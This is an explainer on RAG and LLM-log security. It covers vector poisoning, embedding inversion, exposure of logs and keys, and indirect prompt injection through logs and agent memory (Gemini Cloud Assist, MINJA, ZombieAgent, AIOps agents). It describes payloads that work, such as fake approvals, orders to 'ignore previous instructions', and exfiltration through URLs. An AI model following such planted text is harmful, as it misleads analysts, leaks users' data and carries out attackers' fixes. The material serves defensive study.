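In membership inference, an attacker tests whether a guessed record is in the store. This is easier when the search returns similarity scores, because an exact copy of a stored chunk scores 1. A lower score is ambiguous, since a form letter to one customer is much like the same letter to another. An application can make the test harder by not returning the scores.

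An attacker with stolen vectors can test unlimited guesses offline, which can recover details that inversion misses. Suppose a former employee remembers the refund page but not the current refund limit. He could write a version of the page for each limit from $50 to $5,000 in steps of $50, embed all 100 versions, and look for the one whose vector matches the stolen one. This needs no inversion model and works on chunks of any length, but he must have the same embedding model and know the rest of the chunk nearly word for word. Standard contracts and filled-in forms are therefore more exposed than their length suggests.

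### What write access adds

The open databases UpGuard found also let anonymous visitors change records. In a demonstration on Chroma, UpGuard uploaded misleading documents, deleted correct ones, and replaced others with text that sent users to an attacker's site. An attacker with write access can plant text without going through normal ingestion. They can also change a record's metadata, such as by relabelling one tenant's chunk so that another tenant's search returns it.

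An attacker who can write vectors directly can attach any text to any vector, so he doesn't have to guess what users will ask, as an attacker who plants text through a form does. The Black-Hole attack in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database* places vectors where they will be close to almost every question.

The best place is the centre of a group of vectors. If *c* is the centre, *x* and *y* are two vectors drawn independently from the group, and *m* is the average squared distance from a vector to the centre, then

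E‖*x* − *c*‖² = *m*, but E‖*x* − *y*‖² = 2*m*

A vector is therefore closer to the centre than to a typical neighbour, by a factor of about √2. In two or three dimensions this doesn't matter much, because some neighbours are always far closer than average. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly all distances are close to the average, so hardly any neighbour is closer than the centre. Almost no real texts have vectors near the centre. In the researchers' simulations with a single group, the centre was almost never a vector's nearest neighbour at 10 dimensions and almost always was at 1,000.

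Real collections cover many subjects, so a vector planted at one centre isn't retrieved for every question. Planting all the vectors at the overall centre filled about 30% of the places in the top ten results. The researchers filled more by using a standard clustering method to split the collection into more than 3,000 groups and planting vectors at the centre of each. This requires a copy of the stored vectors, but an attacker without read access can instead embed questions from public datasets with the same embedding model and plant vectors at the centres of those embeddings.

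The researchers also tested a filter. It uses a small sample of stored vectors as searches and deletes any vector that turns up unusually often. These are the shares of top-ten places that planted vectors took with an embedding model called Contriever:

| Collection | Centres from stolen vectors | After the filter | Centres from public questions | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% | 7% | 93% | 92% |
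| Natural Questions | 53% | 2% | 81% | 68% |
| MS MARCO | 55% | 2% | 39% | 17% |

Public questions often worked better than stolen vectors because questions resemble one another in form, so their vectors cluster away from those of the documents. A filter that searches with document vectors therefore misses what the attacker planted near the question vectors. The attack took no more than 30% of the places on 4 of 14 collections, where questions and documents had very similar vectors.

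The planted vectors made up about 1% of each collection. On MS MARCO that is about 88,000 records, which any count of new records would reveal, though the paper calls the number small. A company with 20,000 chunks would have to notice 200 planted ones. The damage to answers was smaller than one would expect from the retrieval figures. In a test with a full question-answering system, the score for correct answers (F1) fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions.

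Another defence is to recentre all the vectors and rescale them to the same length. This cut the planted share to between 2% and 12%, but the search then found only 59% to 77% of the results it should have. Re-embedding the whole collection with a new model removes the planted vectors, but the researchers reject it as too expensive for frequent use. This seems too pessimistic for text, since embedding all of MS MARCO would cost about $60 at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quoted.

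A company can avoid most of the problem by computing every vector itself from the text. The support company already does this for tickets submitted through its form, so a stranger filing tickets can't mount this attack as described. Companies that download public datasets with ready-made vectors are more exposed. In three such datasets, planted vectors reached the top ten for at least 93% of questions. Re-embedding a sample of downloaded records and comparing the results with the supplied vectors should expose a planted vector, because it isn't the real embedding of its text.

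### Altered passages under an unchanged index

An attacker can also edit a stored chunk's text without changing its vector. If the attacker raises the refund limit from $300 to $3,000, the system still retrieves the chunk for questions about refunds, and monitoring the vectors won't reveal the change.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how altered passages affected a small Llama model that was given three passages per question and told to answer only from them. A program altered passages after retrieval by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a "not". The "fooled" rate is the share of runs in which the model answered incorrectly from the altered passages, counting only those in which it answered correctly from the clean ones.

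| Passages altered | Fooled | Answers repeating the false detail | Answers declining to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31% |
| 1 | 36% | 11% | 35% |
| 2 | 54% | 24% | 46% |
| 3 | 72% | 15% | 63% |

Most of the harm came from questions the model no longer answered. With all three passages altered, it repeated the false detail only 15% of the time and more often declined to answer. Declining didn't mean it had detected the change, because in more than half of the answers that repeated a false detail, the model also declared the context insufficient. It readily repeated false names and numbers but almost never an inserted "not", so an edit like changing a refund limit is the most likely to work.

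The study used only 37 distinct questions, and the 72% could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 92%. It replaces an earlier version in which a programming error put an altered passage into the supposedly clean baseline. Fasolino withdrew several claims from that version, including a ranking of the three kinds of edit. One result best explains the others. The model refused all 147 times when given true but irrelevant passages, although it answered 84% correctly with no passages. A model strictly instructed to rely on retrieved text has nothing to check that text against.

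A keyed checksum can detect edits like these. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) describes a system that computes one checksum over the text and vector of each public record together, so the check fails if someone changes either without the key. The system runs this check when a user's session starts. To catch an edit made between the search and the prompt, it would have to check again as it assembles the prompt. A checksum doesn't protect against a false document added through normal ingestion, because the system would compute a valid checksum for that document too.

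### Noise and differential privacy

The remaining defences try to make stolen vectors harder to invert, which helps only if the thief doesn't also get the text.

The simplest method adds a small random number to each number in the vector. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this against vec2text, which inverts embeddings by repeatedly correcting its guesses. They used GTR-base vectors of scientific abstracts cut to 32 tokens. NDCG measures search quality from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a reconstruction shares with the original, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

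| Standard deviation of the noise | Search quality (NDCG) | Words recovered (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | 94 |
| 0.001 | 0.242 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 0.230 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 0.206 | 22 |

Adding noise of 0.01 to the vectors removes most of the words that an inversion model trained on clean vectors can recover, and lowers search quality by about 5%. Doubling the noise lowers search quality by 15%. An attacker who knew about the noise could train on noisy vectors and would probably recover more.

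Noise of 0.01 also does little against guessing. Suppose the attacker has narrowed a chunk down to two versions whose clean vectors have a cosine of 0.999. Those vectors are about 0.045 apart, and choosing the one closer to the noisy vector will identify the right version about 99% of the time. Adding fresh noise to each copy weakens the defence further, because someone with 25 copies can average them and cut the noise to a fifth. A company that uses noise should add it once and store the result.

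Differential privacy turns noise into a guarantee. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two texts *x* and *x′* and any set of possible outputs *S*,

P(*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*x′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

When ε and δ are small, the output gives an attacker little evidence about which text went in, whatever method they use. The standard formula for the amount of noise is σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, where Δ is the largest possible distance between two vectors, which is 2 for vectors of length 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7. A typical number in a 768-number vector of length 1 is about 0.04, so the noise would be far larger than the data and search would be close to random.

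Some researchers use a weaker form, whose guarantee weakens as two texts become less alike. This form needs far less noise and can hide which of two similar sentences a customer wrote, but not whether she was writing about a refund or a medical condition. Feng and colleagues didn't test either form, so their results for noise don't come with a guarantee.

### Secret transformations

Another possible defence is to multiply every vector by a secret number. The cosine between two vectors depends only on their directions, so search works as before. But an attacker can remove the scaling without learning the secret by dividing each vector by its length. If the company turns (4, 3) into (40, 30), the attacker divides by 50 and gets (0.8, 0.6), the same result as dividing (4, 3) by its length, 5. Feng and colleagues therefore don't count rescaling as a defence.

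A secret rotation is harder to undo because it changes the vectors' directions while keeping the angles between them. Search quality again stays the same, and an off-the-shelf inversion model would fail. But the rotation should not stop an attacker who has some texts and their rotated vectors, for example from tickets he filed himself. Chen and colleagues' ALGEN attack fits a matrix to such pairs, and that matrix would account for the rotation.

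### Encryption

Zhou and colleagues encrypt each user's chunks and vectors before storing them. When a user asks a question, the system checks her identity, decrypts her whole private collection, and searches it in the ordinary way. Search quality shouldn't suffer, because the search runs on the original vectors, but the decryption adds time. In one of their two designs, each record also contains the key to the next, so the system has to decrypt them in order.

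The security proof assumes that the attacker sees only what is on disk and that special hardware protects the keys. Under those conditions, a stolen backup is useless for inversion, and a tenant can't read another tenant's records without that tenant's key. The proof doesn't cover an intruder who has taken over a user's login, or an injected instruction to output text the assistant has just decrypted.

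If the company doesn't trust the supplier's running server, the server has to search without decrypting anything. Some systems do this with encryption that hides the vectors but preserves which of them are closest together. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) examined one such system, Quiver, on a collection of news articles. Anyone watching the server could see the identifiers of the records it returned. These were random strings, but they stayed the same from one query to the next, so an observer could work out which records tended to come back together. Such records are probably about similar subjects, so an attacker who recognised one of them, such as a ticket he had filed, could guess what the others were about.

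### Shadow queries

Feng and colleagues propose replacing each document's vector with the vectors of ten short questions or search phrases that the document would answer. A language model writes these "shadow queries", and the system embeds them and shuffles the vectors. When a user's question matches a shadow query, the system looks up the corresponding document in a separate list. An attacker who inverts a stolen vector gets a shadow query rather than the document's text.

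They tested it on ten collections, with 100 questions from each and every document cut to 32 tokens. The attacks were vec2text and one designed for this defence, in which the attacker gathers the vectors most similar to a stolen one, inverts them all, and has a language model piece the document together. The averages across the ten collections are:

| Defence | Attack | Search quality (NDCG) | Words recovered (ROUGE-1) |
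|---|---|---|---|
| None | vec2text | 0.431 | 91 |
| Noise of 0.01 | vec2text | 0.429 | 40 |
| Shadow queries | vec2text | 0.415 | 27 |
| Shadow queries | Adapted attack | 0.415 | 34 |

Shadow queries protect better than noise against vec2text, but their advantage shrinks against the adapted attack. On HotpotQA, FEVER and Climate-FEVER, the adapted attack recovered more words against shadow queries than vec2text recovered from noisy vectors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to shadow queries, because nobody adapted an attack to the noise. Search quality also varied more than the average suggests. It rose slightly on scientific claims and fell by 0.07 on ArguAna, the collection of arguments.

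Word overlap may also be the wrong measure. One shadow query in the paper asks whether a certain protein reduces tumours in multiple myeloma, which reveals the subject and much of the finding. Depending on the collection, a document's ten shadow queries together contained between 48% and 80% of its words. Shadow queries are also short, and inversion works best on short texts. The inversion model had trained on 32-token passages, so a model trained on questions might recover the queries more accurately.

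The method uses a language model to process every document, stores ten vectors in place of one, and needs a safe place for the list that links vectors to documents. An attacker who also steals that list no longer has to work out which shadow queries belong together. With full-length scientific abstracts, search quality was 0.65, compared with 0.59 with no defence. The researchers couldn't measure how much an attacker would recover from these abstracts because their inversion model handled only short texts.

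## What prompt-completion logs hold and how they leak

Protecting stored vectors achieves little if a thief can get the same text elsewhere, often from the prompt-completion log. The support company could add noise to its vectors and encrypt its chunks, yet still send the refund page in plain text to its tracing vendor whenever a customer asks for a refund.

### What one trace contains

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. It divides a trace into spans, one for each step, such as a search, a call to the model or a call to a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists what a span can record about a language model, and warns that most of the text fields may contain sensitive information. For the customer with the double charge, a full trace would look like this:

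| Part of the trace | What it contains here | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The assistant's rules and tone | The developers |
| User's message | Her complaint, and anything she pasted into it | The customer and support staff |
| Retrieved chunks | The refund limit and the approving manager's name | Support and finance staff |
| Tool arguments | Her account number and email address | Support staff |
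| Tool results | Her invoices and billing address | Support and finance staff |
| Answer | The reply about her refund | The customer and support staff |
| Request headers | The secret key for the model provider's service | A few operations engineers |

OpenTelemetry's list has no field for request headers, the lines at the start of a web request, but headers can end up in a trace by accident.

An engineer who fixes the assistant may not have permission to open the refund page in the wiki. But she can open this customer's trace in the dashboard and read the chunk there, because the service account fetched it and the trace records what the model received. She can also search all traces for a word such as "approve" and find passages from any restricted page retrieved for a customer's question. The vendor's staff may be able to do the same.

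Turning off the field for retrieved documents would still leave the chunk's text in the input messages, because the system pasted it into the prompt. The field itself needs only an identifier and a score for each document. Tool results also appear in the input messages. OpenTelemetry's sample input, a question about the weather in Paris, includes both the call to a weather tool and the tool's result.

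An application usually resends the earlier messages with each new one, so a log that records every call in full stores the first exchange again each time. For a conversation of *n* exchanges, the log holds *n*(*n* + 1)/2 exchanges, counting repeats, which is 55 for a conversation of ten. If a customer asks the company to erase her first message from that conversation, the company has to find it in ten records.

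### What gets recorded by default

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers of tracing libraries not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in. It cites storage costs, regulation and the need for different access rules for operational data and user data. A team that wants the text can record it on the spans, which suits testing before release. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and recording only a reference on the span. These conventions are still in development, so the details may change.

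Commercial tracing products don't necessarily follow this default. According to *The AI Observability Leak*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, hosted products are usually set up to capture the entire request and response. The post describes a security team that found its prompts and answers going to an outside logging service with which the company had no data-processing agreement. The logged data included medical summaries, payment keys that support agents had pasted in by accident, and a confidential acquisition memo. An engineer had set up the connection during a hackathon. The post doesn't name the company, so readers can't verify the story, but a leak by this route is plausible. The post also warns that a routine update to a tracing library can start capturing tool results without anyone approving the change. Reviewers should therefore inspect the data the application sends rather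 than rely on the documentation, which describes only the intended behavior.

### Copies and how long they last

The application logs the customer's request, and a crash report may contain another copy. Many companies also route model calls through a gateway, a program that manages keys and spending for several model providers, and the gateway keeps records too. The tracing vendor has the full trace, and the model provider logs the same prompt and answer.

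OpenAI's retention periods in this table come from its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The other vendors' periods come from tianpan.co, which relies on the vendors' documentation. Vendors change these terms, so a company should check its own contract.

| Copy | Retention | How a customer can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API logs | 30 days | A zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI logs nothing |
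| Anthropic's API logs | 7 days, down from 30 before late 2025 | A zero-data-retention agreement |
| LangSmith, hosted, ordinary traces | 14 days | Run the product on its own servers |
| LangSmith, hosted, traces with user feedback | 400 days | Run the product on its own servers |
| Langfuse, hosted | Depends on the plan | Run the product on its own servers |

Text stays exposed until its last copy is deleted. If a company negotiates zero retention with its model provider but sends the same prompts to a hosted tracing product, the tracing vendor may still hold them 400 days later.

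In LangSmith, clicking a thumbs-down button extends a trace's retention from 14 days to 400. Suppose the support assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and customers rate 5% of them. After 400 days, the system holds about 133,000 unrated traces and 200,000 rated ones. Many of the rated ones are probably complaints, in which customers tend to explain their problems at length.

Some copies have no expiry date. Engineers save conversations that went wrong as an evaluation set, a collection of cases for testing each new version of the assistant. *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), a filing by The New York Times in a copyright case, describes 78 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had gathered by June 2023 for tests related to copyrighted text. OpenAI had removed identifying details from the conversations and still had the set in 2026.

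Engineers also export traces to get help. They email a trace to the database supplier or paste it into an internal ticket, and anyone with access to that email or ticket can then read it. In the support company, a trace pasted into a ticket could return to the retrieval store, since the assistant searches old tickets.

### Logs left open to the internet

In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a database that anyone could query from a browser without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. A column for span names suggests that DeepSeek used the table to monitor its services, so the chats were probably there as a by-product.

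The oldest entries dated from 6 January, and Wiz apparently published its findings on 29 January, the date of Fortune (2025)'s report. The log therefore covered about three weeks at most, but the database may have been open for less time. Wiz didn't say how many users the entries concerned, and it limited its queries to avoid intruding further. Wiz had full control of the database, so an attacker could presumably have altered or deleted the records as well as read them. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

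A year later, a much larger exposure came to light at Chat & Ask AI, a mobile app made by Codeway. According to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), an independent researcher called Harry said he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The total is his own count, although 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* also drew on emails its reporters had seen. The messages included questions about suicide and drug-making.

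Digital Watch's *Security flaw reveals AI chat histories at scale* attributes the exposure to a Firebase database without proper access controls. Firebase is Google's hosted service for app developers, who write their own rules about who may read the data. Harry told Codeway about the error on 20 January 2026, and the company reportedly fixed it in all its apps within hours, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Nobody outside Codeway knows how long the database had already been open.

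Chat & Ask AI is a "wrapper" that passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Choosing the provider they trusted most would not have protected users' chats, because the app kept its own history of every chat.

In both cases, as with the Chroma databases that UpGuard found, someone had left a database open, and a visitor could read it without knowing anything about language models. Neither case involved prompt injection or embedding inversion.

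### Keys in LiteLLM's traces

A log can also expose information that even its authorized readers should never see. *Incident Report* (18 March 2026), from the widely used gateway LiteLLM, describes how secret keys got into LiteLLM's records.

A request to the LiteLLM gateway has a header containing a key that proves the sender may use the service. LiteLLM keeps the headers in memory while it handles the request and isn't meant to log them. Customers can add custom guardrails, which are their own checks on what goes to the model. A guardrail should return a short result, such as "allowed", but some returned the whole internal record of the request, including the headers. LiteLLM logs guardrail results, and it failed to remove the headers first. The keys then appeared in plain text in spend logs, which administrators can open, and in OpenTelemetry traces, which anyone with access to the monitoring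 system can read.

LiteLLM gives the duration as "unknown" and doesn't say how many customers the bug affected. It fixed the bug in version 1.82.3 and advised customers with such guardrails to check which logs they had kept from the affected period and to replace any keys that might be in them.

The bug was narrower than the open databases because it didn't let outsiders in and required a guardrail that returned too much. But a leaked key can do more damage than a leaked chat. Reading the refund page in a trace reveals the refund limit, but anyone who copies a key can use the service as the company until the company cancels the key, even if it deletes the trace.

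### A court order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court can also override a company's retention period. On 13 May 2025, in the copyright case The New York Times and other newspapers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can be critical evidence once a lawsuit begins.

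According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and business customers of its API. It didn't cover API customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. It also didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, although OpenAI does store their conversations, and the court clarified Enterprise's exclusion on 27 May. If the support company had used the ordinary API that summer, OpenAI would have had to keep the prompts of the company's customers past the usual 30 days, even though the company had nothing to do with the case and may have promised to delete them quickly.

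OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended by agreement as of 26 September, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains the newspapers had supplied. OpenAI says the remaining data runs from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team can open it. The April start is probably due to the 30-day period, since chats that users had deleted in mid-April would still have existed on 13 May.

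The newspapers also wanted to read logs, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to give them 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the judge accepted users' privacy interests as sincere but thought they were protected well enough by the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details, and an existing court order restricting use of the evidence. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

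The newspapers now accuse OpenAI of deleting logs despite the preservation order. They say in their motion that OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million selected conversations because it had deleted them. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denies violating the order. Whoever is right, any company that deletes logs automatically needs a way to stop the deletion when a court requires it, and a record showing that it did.

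Chat logs used as evidence can also become public. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that ChatGPT's conversations with the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, should mostly enter the public court record. OpenAI had asked to keep them sealed, partly citing a US law on stored communications. The judge allowed it to hide only one name and any practical instructions for making weapons, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

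A threat model that assumes old prompts have been deleted can fail because of a court order as well as an attack. A provider's promise to delete data in 30 days is subject to legal exceptions, which OpenAI's terms mention. Wang's order excluded some data that OpenAI stored, such as Enterprise conversations, but another court might include it. No order, however broad, could reach data that OpenAI never stored.

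### What security investigators need

Keeping less data makes attacks harder to investigate. EchoLeak and the attack on Rovo were both hard for a victim to notice, so a trace might have been the only evidence of either. There are good reasons both for the National Cyber Security Centre's logging advice, which can extend to the model's full input and output, and for OpenTelemetry's default of recording neither.

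Much of that evidence can be metadata instead of full text. If the support company discovers a planted ticket, it needs to know which requests retrieved the ticket, which tools the assistant then called, and where the assistant sent emails. For this it needs the ticket's identifier, the times, the tool names and the recipients' addresses. It needs the full text to tell whether the model followed the ticket's instructions, or to find an attack nobody has reported yet.

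The company can therefore keep metadata about every request for a long time and put the text in a separate store with a shorter retention period and fewer readers. For retrieved chunks, it can often record only the identifier and a checksum, without the text. An investigator with access to the refund page can then open it in the wiki, while an engineer without access sees only the identifier and checksum. If somebody has edited the page since the request, the checksum won't match, and the investigator can see what the model received only if the wiki keeps old versions.

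Replacing an account number with a hash, a fixed scramble of it, does not reliably hide it. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, so an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and look for the match. Tianpan.co recommends mixing in a secret value that never leaves the company.

Keeping the text of only a sample of requests reduces the amount of exposed data in proportion, but it also reduces the chance of catching an attack. If thirty requests retrieve a planted ticket and the company keeps a random 1% of texts, the chance that it keeps at least one of the thirty is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. With a 10% sample, the chance is 96%. Keeping every request that a detector flags would help, but detectors miss careful attacks.

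Sampling can also protect developers less than they expect. OpenTelemetry's conventions let developers write a hook that uploads prompts and answers to the separate store. Under the conventions, the hook should run whether or not the system samples the trace. A company that samples 1% of its traces could therefore still store the text of every request, unless its hook does its own sampling.

### Redaction and what it misses

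Redaction software finds sensitive items in a text and replaces them with labels such as "email address". It should run before the trace leaves the company, because a vendor that redacts on arrival has already received the original. It can run in the gateway, or in the tracing library just before the library sends its data. OpenTelemetry's hook can also change the text before the library records it. Tianpan.co suggests treating any field the software doesn't recognise as sensitive, so that a new field stays hidden until someone reviews it.

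Pattern matching works well on keys and card numbers, which have a fixed format, but worse on ordinary language. A pattern for email addresses misses one that a customer has written out as "first dot last at gmail", and names and illnesses have no fixed format. Tools such as Microsoft's Presidio therefore add a language model trained to recognise names and places. There is little public evidence on how often such tools fail on real prompts, but even one that catches 99% of names would miss many. If each of the assistant's 10,000 daily requests contains one name, the tool would miss 100 a day, leaving 1,400 in the log after 14 days and 40,000 after 400 days.

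These tools also miss confidential information that isn't personal data. They would remove the manager's name from the refund page but leave the $300 refund limit. They might remove its authors' names from the acquisition memo in tianpan.co's story and still reveal the deal. LiteLLM's bug had a different cause. The headers were easy to recognise, but nobody had applied the cleaning step to guardrail results.

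Stricter redaction can make a log useless. The 20 million conversations OpenAI first handed over contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, roughly a thousand per conversation. OpenAI called this "intentionally robust". The newspapers' motion quotes Wang as calling the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January 2026. Tianpan.co estimates that redacted traces keep 90% of their value for debugging, but it gives no measurements, and the figure must depend heavily on how much the software removes.

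Because redaction misses things, the company still has to restrict who reads the text. Most engineers can work with metadata alone. A few can have access to the text for a specific incident, with a record of what they opened. The company should also count the vendor's support staff among the readers. After its bug, LiteLLM similarly advised giving access to spend logs and traces only to people who need it.

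The retention period is harder to choose. Seven days of text would be enough for most debugging and leave little for a thief to steal. But Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and the public learned of it in June. A company that wanted to check whether anyone had used the attack on it in the meantime would have needed traces going back five months. With a year of metadata and a week of text, it could have listed the requests that retrieved email from outside senders, but not the instructions in those emails.

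## What happens when models read stored conversations

Language models now read logs too, to grade answers, explain failures and sort security alerts. Assistants use saved conversations to remember their users, semantic caches reuse old answers, and developers fine-tune models (train them further) on past chats. In each case the log becomes an input, so anyone whose text reaches it can attempt indirect prompt injection.

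Suppose the invented company's support assistant can email only the address on a ticket and look up only that customer's account. An outsider files a ticket that includes a false note about what makes replies slow and how to fix it. The assistant has no use for the note, so it sends an ordinary answer and writes a trace containing the whole ticket. Later, an engineer asks a second assistant, which can search every customer's traces and change server settings, why replies have been slow. It finds the note and may act on it, because models don't reliably separate evidence from instructions. A security review of the support assistant alone would have missed this risk.

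An attacker may also find it easier to get a model to read a log entry than a passage in a retrieval store. Log tools often select records by time or error code instead of by meaning, so causing an error can be enough to get an entry selected.

| Use of the record | Who can write to it | What the reading model can do | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading answers | Anyone who talks to the assistant | Set scores, and sometimes pick examples for training | Minutes to days |
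| Alerts and incidents | Anyone who can send a request to a public server | Close alerts, and sometimes run commands | Until an alert or an engineer's question |
| Assistant memory | The user, and the author of any file or email the assistant reads | Use everything the user has connected | Any later chat |
| Semantic cache | Everyone who shares the cache | Nothing new, but the old answer may include an action | Until the entry expires |
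| Fine-tuning | Anyone whose chats the developers select | Nothing at the time, but the new model serves every user | Weeks or months |

### Log and monitoring assistants

Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud customers, can explain log entries. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes how the security company's researchers attacked the assistant without an account. They sent a web request to a test victim's public service and put instructions in the user-agent header, which normally identifies the browser. Google's logging system stored the header. When the victim pressed the button to explain that entry, Gemini included the researchers' phishing link in its summary. The victim could see the planted text only by expanding the prompt details.

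The same thing could happen if an engineer asked why an app was failing for some users, since Gemini would search the logs to answer. In response, Google stopped showing clickable links in log summaries. That blocks the phishing link, but a planted entry could presumably still distort the summary.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often planted log text works. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as a security analyst. Each test had 120 log entries that recorded attacks, such as attempts to break into a database, with planted text added to one field. The model had to label each entry, summarise the incident or recommend a response. These are the success rates with no defence:

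| Planted text | Labelled the attack harmless | Hid or played down the attack in a summary | Recommended no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of approval from a security administrator | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Fake end of the log, followed by a verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Instruction disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is a rough control because it shows the model recognised the attacks when the planted text had no effect. Most of the misleading summaries omitted or downplayed the attack without calling it harmless, so software that searched for the word "benign" would miss them.

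The logs were synthetic, the model is old, and success rates of this kind go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator based on earlier studies. It predicted that a plain order to ignore instructions would get 92% of attacks labelled harmless, but none actually were.

That result also bears on Park's 2025 study from Trend Micro, *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*. Park built a customer-service agent called Pandora and planted text in a field that customers fill in, such as feedback or delivery instructions. The text began with an order to ignore all previous instructions. When a staff member asked for the customer's purchase record, the model wrote a phishing email to her colleagues instead of a summary. Park gives no success rates, so the study shows that the attack can work but not how often it would work against a current model.

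An attack on an agent that can repair servers could do more damage. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that diagnose faults from telemetry (logs, traces and performance measurements). Their tool planted text in malformed requests to a test social network, because applications usually record the input that caused an error. After 120 requests, 29 telemetry records contained the planted text. The burst of errors also triggered the alert that started the agent.

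The planted text gave a false cause for the errors and suggested installing software from a source the attacker had chosen. An agent running GPT-4o read this in the web server's logs and adopted both the diagnosis and the fix. It also added the server's real version number, which the attacker hadn't supplied and which would probably make the proposal more convincing to an engineer reviewing it. Ordinary injected commands mostly failed, and the agents often flagged them as suspicious. The text that worked looked like part of the task, as it did in EchoLeak.

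Models that grade answers usually have fewer tools, but their mistakes can spread. A customer could write that a supervisor has already approved the reply, much like the false approvals in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. If the grader accepted this, a bad reply would get a good score, and the company might then save it as a training example.

### Assistant memory

Some agents save each request along with the reasoning they used to answer it. When a similar request arrives, they retrieve a few of these records as examples to follow. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can corrupt such a memory if all users share it. Their attack, MINJA, can make a hospital agent fetch patient B's records when a doctor asks about patient A:

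1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B.
2. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and looks up B. The system saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter version of the claim. The agent retrieves the earlier record and copies its reasoning.
4. The attacker keeps shortening the claim until the question looks ordinary but the saved reasoning still sends the agent to B.

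The final record is easy to retrieve because its question resembles one a doctor would ask. Across three kinds of agent running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the record the attacker wanted. The agents then followed the false reasoning for 76.8% of the victims' questions, ranging from 57% on one hospital database to 99% for a shopping agent.

These memories were small. In the hospital and shopping tests, the memory started with four records or none, and the attacker asked 15 questions for every 50 from other users. When Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one hospital database but stayed above 80% in the other two tests. The attack might be much weaker in a memory with thousands of records, unless few of them concern the patient or product the attacker has chosen.

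ChatGPT's memory is separate for each user, so strangers can't write to it by asking questions, but they can write to it through a file. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a document that a victim shares with ChatGPT, with hidden instructions to save two rules to memory. Under the first rule, whenever the user sends a message, ChatGPT reads an email with a certain subject line and carries out the instructions in it. Under the second, it saves any sensitive information the user shares.

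OpenAI had anticipated part of this attack. Within a single chat, ChatGPT couldn't use its memory after using a connector, the feature that links it to Gmail and other services. It also wouldn't open an attacker's web addresses from memory. But it could read memory first and then use a connector, and the saved rule didn't have to include a web address because it referred to an email that did. The attacker could presumably change the instructions later by sending another email with the same subject.

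The email listed a ready-made web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT leaked the stolen text by opening them in the order that spelled it out. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, but that didn't prevent this attack because ChatGPT opened each address exactly as written. The attacker's rules stayed active in new chats. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. The findings were published on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

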